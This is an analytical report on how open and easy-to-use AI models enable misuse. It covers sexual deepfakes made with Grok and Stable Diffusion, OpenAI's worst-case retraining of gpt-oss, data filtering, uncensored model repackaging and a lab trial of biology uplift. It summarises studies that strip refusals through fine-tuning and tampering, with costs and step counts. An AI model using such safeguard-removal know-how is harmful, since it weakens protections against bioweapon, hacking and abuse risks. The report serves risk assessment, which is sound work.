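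Grok was abused on a large scale even though its weights were not public, so open weights were not necessary for such abuse. Users did not have to install anything, find a specialist or move a picture between sites, because they could request an image and reach an audience in the same place. DALL-E 2 was also closed, but it differed in having OpenAI's filters and account checks. Unlike Stability AI, xAI could still tighten the rules for every user at once.

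### Did easier tools cause the growth?

The timing fits the idea that easier tools drove the abuse, but in the same years models also improved, and newspapers and advertisers told more people that such images were possible. Lakatos judged the main driver to be more capable and accessible open image models, which let many small operators set up services cheaply. This is an analyst's judgement, and it does not separate the effect of better models from that of easier use.

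The best evidence that the model itself matters is Stable Diffusion 2.0, which Stability AI released in November 2022, again with open weights, after filtering adult content out of its training data. Kamachee and colleagues counted 37,075 sexual models that users of the main sharing site had built on the first generation, 19,015 on the 2023 version called SDXL, and only 186 on the filtered version. The same communities and kinds of tools were available throughout, so they were not enough when the model was poor at the task.

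Much of that gap, though, exists because few people used the filtered version for anything. The paper's ratios imply that people built about a hundredth as many models of any kind on it as on the first generation, and that the sexual share was about half as large. Some users wrote that they had abandoned it because it could not produce sexual images, while others complained that it was also bad at celebrities and artists' styles. Anyone who disliked it could keep using the older version, so the filter probably moved abusers elsewhere without stopping many.

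Filtering did not always work. Alibaba reported, in a single sentence without details, that it had filtered inappropriate content from Wan's training data, but Wan still became the video model most used for abuse.

The release of Flux in August 2024 also suggests that better image models contributed to the rise in customised models depicting real people. Uploads of these jumped that month, when the sharing site was almost two years old. Of the Flux-based models that Hawkins and colleagues examined, 29% depicted real people, against 7% of those based on Stable Diffusion. However, Flux was easier to customise as well as better, so we cannot tell from its release how much each change contributed. Hawkins and colleagues credit cheap customisation for most of the rise.

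The effect of publicity is harder to assess. *(Don't) Look at This Photograph* (Patane, 2026) traced about 45,000 accounts on X, very likely automated, that posted over 74,000 advertisements for one service between April 2025 and February 2026. The ten busiest accounts got almost no response, so advertising on that scale does not necessarily bring in many users. News coverage probably affects the figures more, because people learn from it that the services exist and that they can report the results.

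Most likely, a sufficiently realistic model was necessary, and easier tools then determined how many people could use it. The Grok case supports this, since abuse surged within weeks of a capable model becoming available in an app that millions of people already used.

Removing the tools would be a more direct test. In May 2025 the largest model-sharing site banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. Users re-uploaded over 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, where some stayed for months. The following winter, Cui and colleagues found links to 1,451 sexual models on the forum. Nearly all were on a single archive site, and 63% of those had been deleted from their original host at least once. The ban is therefore weak evidence of how far abuse would fall if the tools disappeared.

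## gpt-oss, 2025: the work needed to adapt a released model

Within about a month of Stable Diffusion's release, a tool let people teach an image model a particular person's face. Adapting a language model can be almost as quick, or a well-funded team can fail at it, depending on what has to change. In one of the best-documented attempts, before OpenAI released the gpt-oss models as open weights on 5 August 2025, its specialists retrained the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, to be as good as they could make it at biology and hacking.

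### What fine-tuning takes

Fine-tuning requires examples, computing time, software, and the judgement to tell whether it worked. Computing time is often the cheapest of these. *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) reports that an experiment fine-tuning models to sort safe prompts from unsafe ones took a total of 109 hours on rented RTX 4090 gaming cards and cost $88.60, including setup and downloads. The main experiment's training runs took only 45 of those hours, and the rest went on pilots, data preparation and follow-ups.

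Harder skills cost more to train. In *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026), each ordinary fine-tuning run on protein data took up to three days on one H100. Each reinforcement-learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the attempts that score well, took up to seven days on one H200. At Thunder Compute's price of $3.99 an hour for an H200, a seven-day run would cost about $670, and all eight reinforcement-learning runs at most $5,400.

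The software is mostly free. *An Empirical Analysis of Fine-Tuning Large Language Models on Bioinformatics Literature* (2026) describes a team that used ready-made scripts from the company Unsloth to train four models with 3 to 27 billion parameters. Before training, the team built a set of questions and answers and tested existing models on it.

The result is hard to judge because a rising score can mislead. WMDP-Bio is a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge related to weapons, with four options per question, so guessing scores about 25%. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46%. A beginner whose model rose from 25% to 46% might conclude that it had learned biology when it had only learned to prefer long answers.

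### Training a small correction

Most of a language model's weights sit in large grids of numbers called matrices. Full fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, leaves the original grid alone and trains two thin grids, which multiply together to give a correction of the right size:

new grid = original grid + (tall thin grid × short wide grid)

The rank is the width of the tall grid, which is also the height of the wide one. Take a grid of 10 rows and 10 columns, which has 100 weights. At rank 1, LoRA trains one column of 10 numbers and one row of 10. Multiplying each number in the column by each number in the row gives all 100 corrections from only 20 trained numbers. The price is that every row of the correction is a multiple of the same pattern. A higher rank allows more varied corrections and costs more:

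trained numbers = rank × (rows + columns)

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives a grid 4,096 numbers wide and a rank of 8 as realistic values. If the grid is square, LoRA trains 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers. The full grid has 4,096 × 4,096, or about 16.8 million numbers, which is 256 times as many.

The usual training method stores about three extra numbers for every weight it changes, so fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes four times the memory of running it. LoRA saves memory because it stores those extra numbers only for the small grids. The original weights still have to be in memory, so for a model the size of GPT-3, LoRA cuts the number of trained parameters by a factor of about 10,000 but the memory by a factor of only three.

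### Changing a model's manner

Fine-tuning works best when it changes how a model uses knowledge it already has. For example, training Alpaca to answer requests cost under $600, but its knowledge came from LLaMA. In *Bioalignment* (2026), fine-tuning made a Llama model and a small Qwen model more favourable towards biological systems, and no score on five standard tests moved by more than 2.4 percentage points.

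Refusing a request is also a matter of how a model responds rather than what it knows, so it is easy to undo. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tried nine kinds of tampering on 21 open models, including five that other researchers had hardened. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by how fully and convincingly a model complied with harmful requests. For each model, at least one kind of tampering gave a score above 0.74 while lowering its score on a general-knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit on the drop in general knowledge, some models agreed to everything but may have lost the ability to give useful help.

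The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards. They may not need to do it themselves, because other people publish "uncensored" copies of popular open models. For this kind of change, ordinary actors only have to wait until someone else uploads a modified copy.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* assumes a much more capable adversary, one with strong machine-learning skills who can collect specialist data and spend millions of dollars on computing, but cannot train a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's team simulated this adversary with the reinforcement-learning software it uses for its own reasoning models.

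The team first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly 0%, and it could keep its scores on tests such as GPQA. The team then trained separate versions for biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and for hacking, with a command line and practice puzzles.

It compared the biology version with o3, a leading closed OpenAI model from earlier that year, and with the open models DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

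| Biology test | Retrained gpt-oss against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how, multiple choice | One point better | Level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory instructions (ProtocolQA) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Long written answers on biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Troubleshooting unpublished laboratory instructions | Worse | Clearly better |
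| Four tests by the non-profit SecureBio, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 |

Most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and adding the browser. On the written answers, the released model scored zero because it refused, while the retrained model scored above the human experts' 20%. The retrained model still scored below the experts' 54% on ProtocolQA, even though the team had built training data to address that weakness.

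Training hardly improved the model's hacking ability. The team trained it on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. On professional-level puzzles it had not seen, the gain was within the margin of error, and o3 still scored higher. On five simulated networks, every model scored zero unless it got hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so removing refusals did not help. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too early on a promising approach. Other methods raised the score by four points at most.

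OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to the biological abilities of open models but did not advance the frontier. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisers judged that even the retrained versions did not reach the company's "High" risk level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

OpenAI did not retrain the other open models it compared with gpt-oss, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. OpenAI may also have underestimated how capable gpt-oss could become, because it used limited training data and simple tools. OpenAI suggests that restoring the hazardous text it had removed before training might have brought further gains.

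Outsiders could check only part of the work. METR (2025), which reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. One led OpenAI to correct a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated scores and to rerun every model. METR also asked for clear criteria for "High". OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but it did not share them. Readers can therefore check the comparison with o3 more easily than the claim that the model stayed below "High".

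### What the result says about ordinary actors

A hobbyist with $2,000 has at most 1/500 of the budget OpenAI assumed. If a laboratory's specialists could not make gpt-oss much better at hacking, a hobbyist with the same model and the methods of August 2025 almost certainly could not either. OpenAI's partial success in biology is much weaker evidence of what the hobbyist could do, because it relied on the company's own software and on datasets that, according to the study, a novice probably could not build.

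This reasoning assumes that the hobbyist works alone. METR mentions a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own purposes and then publishes the weights. OpenAI's threat model excluded that case, but the hobbyist could then use the retrained model without doing the retraining. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* calls testing under hostile retraining a necessary step before open release, and the possibility that others will share retrained models is a good reason for it.

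The skill needed for fine-tuning is also changing. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* uses a case study of a non-expert user to argue that coding assistants are reducing the time and computational biology experience needed to adapt biological models. An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, concludes that once a model can do the engineering, safeguards mainly become harder to get around rather than preventing it. Assistants cannot supply unpublished data as easily, so obtaining training examples may become the main obstacle.

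### Removing knowledge before training

Developers have tried to make that obstacle larger. One approach, unlearning, suppresses hazardous knowledge in a finished model. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in an update to the *International AI Safety Report*, cite research in which fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples reversed unlearning. Developers can instead filter the training text so that the model never learns the material.

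O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI and the research group EleutherAI, tested filtering by training models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. Their strictest filter removed every document with at least two words from a list of biological terms, which was 8.4% of the main training set. The filtered models did far worse than the unfiltered model on WMDP-Bio and about as well on unrelated subjects. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on weapons-related biology papers, or about 305 million tokens. Each step updates the weights once, after the model has processed a small batch of text. Earlier safeguards had failed within several hundred steps.

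The 10,000 steps of retraining cost little, roughly $136 for about 17 hours on two H200s at $3.99 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands. They expect the data to cost more, because the dataset they used and its companion tests had cost over $200,000 to make. They say nobody knows how much such data an attacker would need.

Filtering also has gaps. The filtered models answered well when given a passage containing the answer, so a search tool could supply much of what training had left out. O'Brien and colleagues also tried training on deliberately false biology as an extra defence, but this often raised the test scores instead of lowering them. In other studies, filtering out toxic text did not reliably stop models from producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts but not for manner, which fits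 with how easily fine-tuning changes manner. OpenAI roughly halved its use of several biology datasets when training gpt-oss, but the model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI trained without that cut.

Filtered abilities have proved easier to restore in specialised biological models. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. According to Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models*, 50 fine-tuning steps restored the missing ability and took less than an hour on one H100. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) found that filtering the training data of protein models was effective and selective, but that the effect did not necessarily last under fine-tuning.

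### Steps, tokens and what they leave out

Step counts are hard to compare because steps can cover different amounts of text and each team chooses its own attack. Hossain and colleagues point out that developers of defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of steps, while outside testers find resistance to several hundred at best.

Two studies from 2026 measure resistance in different ways, both using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual medical words and phrases from the training data instead of whole documents. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing. Removing whole documents gave a factor of about 30. Both factors measure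 how much knowledge a model lacks at release, and restoring that knowledge can take far less computing than they suggest.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much training text it took to restore a model's ability to predict medical papers. They filtered medical documents out of the training data and, at regular intervals during training, also pushed the model to predict medical text worse. The table shows how many tokens of medical papers, in thousands, each model had to train on to predict such papers as well as an unfiltered model.

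| Model size (parameters) | Documents filtered | Words filtered | Unlearning after training | Suppression during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 130 | 160 | 170 | 390 |
| 224 million | 120 | 180 | 170 | 470 |
| 521 million | 120 | 180 | 160 | 1,580 |
| 1,030 million | 100 | 230 | 150 | 2,090 |

The largest model was about 20 times as hard to restore after suppression as after document filtering, and this advantage grew with model size. But restoring it after suppression took only 2.09 million tokens, or about 1.6 million words. At the retraining speed in *Deep Ignorance*, two H200s would process that much text in about seven minutes. It is unknown whether the advantage keeps growing in models a thousand times larger.

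Filtering documents out of the training data withstood 305 million tokens of further training in O'Brien and colleagues' study and 100,000 in Glarou and Jaggi's. The studies used different models, subjects and endpoints. Glarou and Jaggi stopped when a model could predict the text of medical papers, which it can do partly by picking up their style, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tested whether the model could answer questions.

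*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenged the *Deep Ignorance* result. A model's weights can be rewritten in forms that give identical answers but learn at different speeds. In a short test of 293 training steps on WMDP-Bio, the strictly filtered model reached 58.5% on the questions it trained on, against 68.9% for the unfiltered one. With its weights rewritten, the filtered model reached 69.3%. Rewriting the unfiltered model's weights instead made it learn more slowly than the filtered one.

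Rosati and colleagues conclude that the filtered model's apparent resistance was an artefact, but their results on questions kept out of training are less decisive. On those questions, the filtered model scored 45.3% in its original form and 54.0% in the faster one, both below the unfiltered model's 60.0%, although scores varied by several points between runs. Filtering may therefore have delayed the return of knowledge by less than the first study suggested. An ordinary actor would probably spend much longer finding suitable data and learning to judge the result than training the model, and none of these counts includes that time.

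## Repackaged chatbots, 2024–2026: from published to easy to install

Hobbyists who want an open-weight chatbot without its safety training can usually download one that someone else has altered. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) counted 3,471 altered models posted on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It also counted 8,164 compressed copies of them. On the code-sharing site GitHub, it found 1,643 applications that used or recommended such a model, and classed 25% of these applications as malicious.

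The compressed copies matter most to home users, because quantization makes a model small enough to fit on a laptop. Only 24% of those who published an original altered model also published compressed copies. Three accounts made 52% of all the copies, and the largest takes requests from the public, so someone who cannot compress a model can ask for a compressed copy.

The second-largest account and its 936 copies have since disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs argues that such removals hardly reduce supply, because other people's copies survive under other names and on other sites. That is plausible, but 10a Labs does not count the copies that survived this removal.

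### How 10a Labs found and sorted the models

10a Labs searched Hugging Face for 55 terms, some in Chinese and Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific accounts had published. This produced 17,727 candidates. OpenAI's GPT-5 then classified each as an original, a compressed copy, a blend of several models, a harmful dataset or a false hit. About 30% were false hits. On GitHub, similar searches produced 44,705 candidates, of which fewer than 4% were kept as applications.

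A keyword search finds altered models only if their owners label them as altered, and it can find more models simply because owners have settled on the same labels. A label also does not prove how a model behaves. 10a Labs cites an earlier study of 8,608 altered models that found they complied with 74.1% of unsafe requests, so some of them still refuse some requests.

The AI classifier adds an unknown number of errors. GPT-5 judged each candidate once, and no person checked a sample of its answers. Even a small error rate matters because most candidates are irrelevant. If GPT-5 kept just 1% of the roughly 43,000 GitHub projects that did not belong, about 430 of the 1,643 applications would be mistakes.

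10a Labs classed 411 of the 1,643 applications as "malicious" because they appeared to be designed for hacking, fraud, writing malware or producing content that is possible only because safeguards are missing. It classed the rest as ambiguous, including tools that a company might use to test its own security. These labels describe a project's apparent purpose and don't show whether anyone uses it. Together, the 1,643 applications have about 11,600 stars (GitHub's bookmarks), an average of seven each. Criminals' own accounts of local models are better evidence of harm.

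### Did an easier installer cause the rise?

Ollama, the free program for running models at home, uses llama.cpp to run them and has an online library of compressed models. The user types one command with a model's name, and Ollama downloads the file, loads it and opens a chat. Other programs can also send requests to Ollama, so a developer can add a chatbot to an application without knowing much about how models work.

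According to 10a Labs, people created about 30 applications a month with altered models in mid-2024 and 140 to 188 a month by late 2025, with growth speeding up in mid-2025. The supply of altered models surged only in November 2025, after new software automated much of the work, and producers went from publishing about 89 originals a month to about 338. 10a Labs concludes that the number of new applications depends more on how easy a model is to install than on how many models exist, and it links the faster growth in mid-2025 to Ollama's growing maturity.

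The November surge cannot have started a rise that began months earlier, but supply could still matter. By mid-2025, people had already published about 1,600 altered models, at 89 a month, and a developer needs only one good one.

The evidence that Ollama caused the rise is weaker. 10a Labs neither defines maturity nor dates it, and Ollama was already easy to install two years earlier. In July 2023, Willison (2023) described a Mac installer and a library from which people could download Llama 2 without an account or a waiting list. The clearest dated step in mid-2025 came on 30 July, when Ollama (2025) released a desktop app for Mac and Windows with a chat window. Ollama had previously worked only through typed commands, as Willison noted, so the app helped people who avoid them, but the programmers who build applications for GitHub had never needed it.

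An independent measurement does not fit the claim well either. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Ollama in the Wild*, scanned the internet daily from February 2025 to February 2026 for Ollama servers that accepted requests from anyone. They found 10,473 on the first day and 16,821 at the peak in late April. By July the number had fallen by 32%, just as growth in applications was speeding up, and it recovered only towards the end of the year. This is weak evidence against 10a Labs' claim, because the scan could not detect a copy of Ollama that accepts requests only from its own computer. Many of the servers it found belonged to cloud and hosting companies.

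Several other things changed at about the same time. AI projects of every kind were multiplying on GitHub. According to GitHub's *Octoverse* (2025), the company's annual report, the number of public projects using software kits for language models grew by 178% in the year to August 2025, which means it multiplied by 2.78. If applications with altered models had merely grown at that rate from 30 a month in mid-2024, the monthly numbers would have been:

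mid-2025: 30 × 2.78 ≈ 83

end of 2025: 30 × 2.78^1.5 ≈ 139

The second figure is almost exactly at the bottom of the range that 10a Labs observed. Steady percentage growth also looks like a sudden acceleration on a plot of monthly counts, because the increase in the last six months is as large as in the whole year before. The comparison is rough, because GitHub counted projects that use a software kit, while 10a Labs counted new applications each month. Still, general growth could explain most of the rise without any change in Ollama.

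Writing an application was also getting easier. GitHub's coding agent proposed more than a million code changes between May and September 2025. GitHub cautions that its activity figures do not establish what AI caused.

The models were also changing. The share of new altered models and copies based on Chinese models rose from 1% in early 2024 to 55% in the second quarter of 2025, mainly because of Alibaba's Qwen family. Developers may have started building because better small models had arrived.

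10a Labs may also have overstated the growth. It dated each project by its publication date but could collect only projects that still existed. Older projects have had more time to disappear, so the early months look less active than they were.

The best evidence for Ollama's importance is that 43% of the applications mention it in their instructions, compared with 14% that mention downloading directly from Hugging Face. One family of altered models powers 30% of the applications, and 10a Labs attributes this mainly to the family's place in Ollama's library. But the family may be in the library because it was already popular. 10a Labs gives the 43% only for the whole period, so readers cannot tell whether Ollama's share rose in mid-2025. A better test would compare the number of new applications using a model before and after it joined the library, for many models that joined on different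 dates.

Most likely, Ollama made these applications easy to build well before 2025, and the boom in AI programming then led many more people to build them.

### Signs that the software is ready

Whatever caused the rise, the 10a Labs data suggest four ways to judge when a released model has working software and a version that suits home computers.

| Indicator | Example | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
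| Compressed copies per model | 2.4 for altered models | A few models attract most of the copies |
| Days from release to the first copy | Less than a day for Qwen3.8-27B | The first copy may not work |
| Listing in an installer's library | 43% of applications mention Ollama | The library may list models that are already popular |
| Applications built | 140 to 188 a month in late 2025 | Developers need time to build them, and few people may use them |

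One producer raises the average number of copies. Its 192 originals have about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each, while everyone else's average about 1.9. Copies also don't always indicate demand. The third-largest copier has published more than 26,000 models of all kinds, and only 6% of them are altered. The share of models with at least one copy within a week of release would be more informative, but 10a Labs does not report it.

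The number of days to the first copy is the closest of the four measures to a usability date, provided that only working copies count. The first compressed copy of Qwen3.8-27B appeared within hours but cut off long prompts. *Broken on Arrival* (Patodiya, 2026), a paper by an independent researcher, tested 305 files from Ollama's official library on programming tasks. Seven were useless, with six solving none of the 164 tasks and the other solving six. All seven were models with at most four billion parameters, compressed to 2 or 3 bits.

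A beginner could easily take these files for working ones, because they produced text at normal speed. When asked for a one-line function that measures the length of a text, one of them wrote a fluent introduction and the function's first line, but left out the code that measures the length. The library's pages carried no warning, and at least five of the files were still there, unchanged, two months after the first test.

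Patodiya rebuilt five of the files from the original weights and got exactly the same numbers, so the damage came from the compression method and not from file corruption. The method treats all weights alike, whereas a better one first runs sample text through the model to find which weights need to be stored most accurately. With this extra step, a 2-bit version of one model went from solving no tasks to solving more than 100 of the 164. The simple method had done little damage to a smaller model from the same family, so nobody can tell from the method alone whether a copy will work. Patodiya's 15-task screening test provides a first check in about 30 seconds per file on one gaming card.

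Some people still struggle to use a model after an installer lists it. In *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) studied discussions from March 2023 to January 2025 on r/LocalLLaMA, a forum for people who run models at home. Ollama was available for most of that time, but members still complained of a steep learning curve, complicated installation and updates that stopped older model files from working. One called the process "a usability nightmare". People also shared compressed models without testing how well they performed.

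*When Models Meet Users* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found similar problems in 662 discussion threads about 38 popular models on Hugging Face. Download permission or licensing came up 137 times, and trouble running the model came up 121 times. So even the access condition can involve a wait when a developer approves each download of an open model. People who have no trouble seldom post about it, so neither study shows what share of users succeed.

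### What download counts miss

Researchers often use downloads to measure a model's popularity, as Liu and colleagues did when choosing which models to study. But each site counts only its own downloads, and the same file can appear on several pages. Patodiya found that one of the broken files in Ollama's library was also on Hugging Face under three other listings, two of them with unrelated names. Anyone who looked only at the original model's page would miss the downloads from all four listings.

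As with customised image models, a download does not prove use. The servers Xu and colleagues found each listed about four models on an average day, but the scan did not show which models were in use. The most common model had only 135 million parameters and is probably better suited to testing an installation than to real work. About a quarter of the 152,137 addresses appeared on only one day. Xu and colleagues think automated tests and briefly rented machines would explain this, and such machines may download the same model again each time they start.

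Installed software goes out of date as well. Xu and colleagues checked servers whose version of Ollama had one of five known security flaws, and found that fewer than 3% had updated by the end of the study. New models often need new software, as Kimi K3 did. Ollama's *all aboard open models* (2026) reports that 8.9 million developers use the program, but probably far fewer could run a newly released model on its first day.

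Download counts can also be far lower than the number of users, because one copy of a model can serve many people. Of the applications that 10a Labs found, 110 mention a connection to the messaging service Telegram, where people can chat with an altered model using only a phone. Download counts don't include these users.

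## The Active Site laboratory trial, 2025: whether a chatbot can supply hands-on skill

Someone who reaches an altered chatbot through Telegram needs no graphics card or special software, because the person who runs the bot provides both. Know-how is harder to pass on, especially for manual tasks. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a research non-profit formerly called Panoplia Laboratories, gave 153 novices eight weeks in a biology laboratory to see how much a chatbot would help them. Of those who had the internet and the best AI models of the day, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those who had only the internet.

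### Skill that is hard to write down

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea of tacit knowledge famous, writing in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people, for example, can recognize a friend's face but cannot explain how. Laboratory work depends on similar abilities. Olvera's *Tacit Knowledge* describes the muscle and sense memory that delicate procedures require, which people learn from mentors rather than from reading.

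In 1995 the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the idea to nuclear weapons. They interviewed American weapons designers, who relied on judgement built up over years of designing and testing alongside older colleagues. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if a whole generation stopped designing weapons, this judgement would fade even though the documents survived, and the weapons would in a sense be "uninvented".

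Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley studied the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes through an oral history. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she says the main barrier to making these weapons is specialised knowledge, partly because living organisms are sensitive to how people handle them and often behave unpredictably. She criticises people who think about these weapons as they do about nuclear ones, and who conclude that biological weapons must be easy to make because the equipment has ordinary uses and anyone can buy it.

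Revill and Jefferson argue that communications technology has already eroded parts of that barrier. A video, for example, can show a movement that a manual describes badly. To measure what a chatbot adds, researchers therefore have to compare it with an internet already full of demonstrations.

### How the trial worked

Active Site recruited adults from the Boston area with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. Most were undergraduates, and half studied a biological subject. Everyone took a four-hour course on using chatbots. Then 77 people, chosen at random, got the internet plus AI, and the other 76 got the internet alone. Each had 39 four-hour sessions, or 156 hours in all.

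The laboratory was fully equipped, but staff gave participants only safety training and a list of goals. Participants had to choose their own methods and select materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks were measuring small amounts of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The middle three were the core tasks and together stood in for the skills needed to make a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site used low-risk materials and kept the tasks unconnected, so nobody carried out the whole process.

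The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions. Both groups could read online forums but not post on them. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Active Site registered in advance that its main measure would be the share of each group that completed all three core tasks.

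### What happened

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The table adds the success rates for single tasks from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | Internet and AI | Internet alone |
|---|---|---|
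| Measuring small amounts of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, but none of these differences is statistically significant when all participants are included. The closest is growing cells (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 51 of 64 with AI grew cells, compared with 40 of 64 without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). That result deserves less weight, because excluding people who dropped out can unbalance randomly assigned groups. People with AI also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner and in fewer attempts.

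Hong and colleagues then looked at partial progress by dividing the last four tasks into 22 steps. For 21 of these steps, more people completed the step in the AI group than in the other group. (Active Site gives 16 of 17 in its summary.) This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the steps are sequential and a group that leads at one step will usually lead at the next. A statistical model estimated an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further. These probabilities are for progress through the steps, not for completing the task, and the analysis was exploratory.

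The results give different usability dates for different tasks. More than half of the internet group learned to grow human cells within eight weeks, so novices with a ready-made laboratory could use that skill without AI if the required success rate is 50%. If the required rate is 60%, only the AI group reached it. Neither group came close to 50% on the core tasks together. The trial also left out buying materials and setting up a laboratory, which would delay a real novice further.

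### What nine completions can and cannot rule out

Only nine of the 153 people completed the core tasks. If AI made no difference, chance alone would put at least four of those nine in the AI group about 76% of the time (P = 0.759). This is not the probability that AI made no difference. The AI group would have needed eight of the nine completions to pass the usual 5% threshold.

The AI group's completion rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances of finishing by about three-quarters or multiplying them by more than two and a half. Two more successes in the AI group would have raised its completion rate above the internet group's.

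The trial is much better at ruling out very large effects. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 succeeded, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 13% for the true success rate among people like them. Even 13% is far below the 40% that Active Site assumed would succeed with AI when it planned the trial's size. It assumed 19% would succeed without AI.

A larger trial could settle whether AI has a moderate effect. It would need about 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had, to have a 90% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. Hong and colleagues calculated that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

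Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in one model, so that the tasks with more successes help inform the estimates for the others. They estimate that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6, so the best guess is a modest benefit. However, they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and it treats skill at measuring liquid as evidence about skill at making a virus.

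### What the forecasters expected

The Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict the result before anyone knew it. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) compares the answers of biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. The table shows the median forecast of how many novices would complete the core tasks.

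| Forecasters | Internet alone | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The typical forecaster in every group overestimated both the novices' ability and how much AI would help them. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, although they expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI. They mainly overestimated the novices, perhaps because people who have practised these techniques for years forget how hard they were to learn. The groups were small, so the differences between them are uncertain.

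The institute also asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. If a later trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the median would rise to 0.7%.

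### Better results in a small pilot and on paper

In a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, participants with AI did better than those without it. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports that ten employees with no laboratory experience were given a three-day task of getting bacteria to take up a piece of DNA and make a harmless protein. Three of the five who had OpenAI's o1 model and the internet succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

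A gap at least that wide would appear by chance about a quarter of the time. Staff also helped people who got stuck, which makes the final success rates hard to interpret. After a second attempt, four of five in the AI group had succeeded. The paper gives three of five for the other group, although its own counts add up to two. Romero-Severson and colleagues regard the study as a pilot and think such trials should focus on observing how AI helps. They saw an earlier version of ChatGPT, which could take in video and sound, repeatedly tell people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

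A study by Scale AI, the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and academic colleagues found a much larger effect on written and computer-based tasks (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*). The study gave novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI got about 17% right, against about 5% for those with only the internet. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4.

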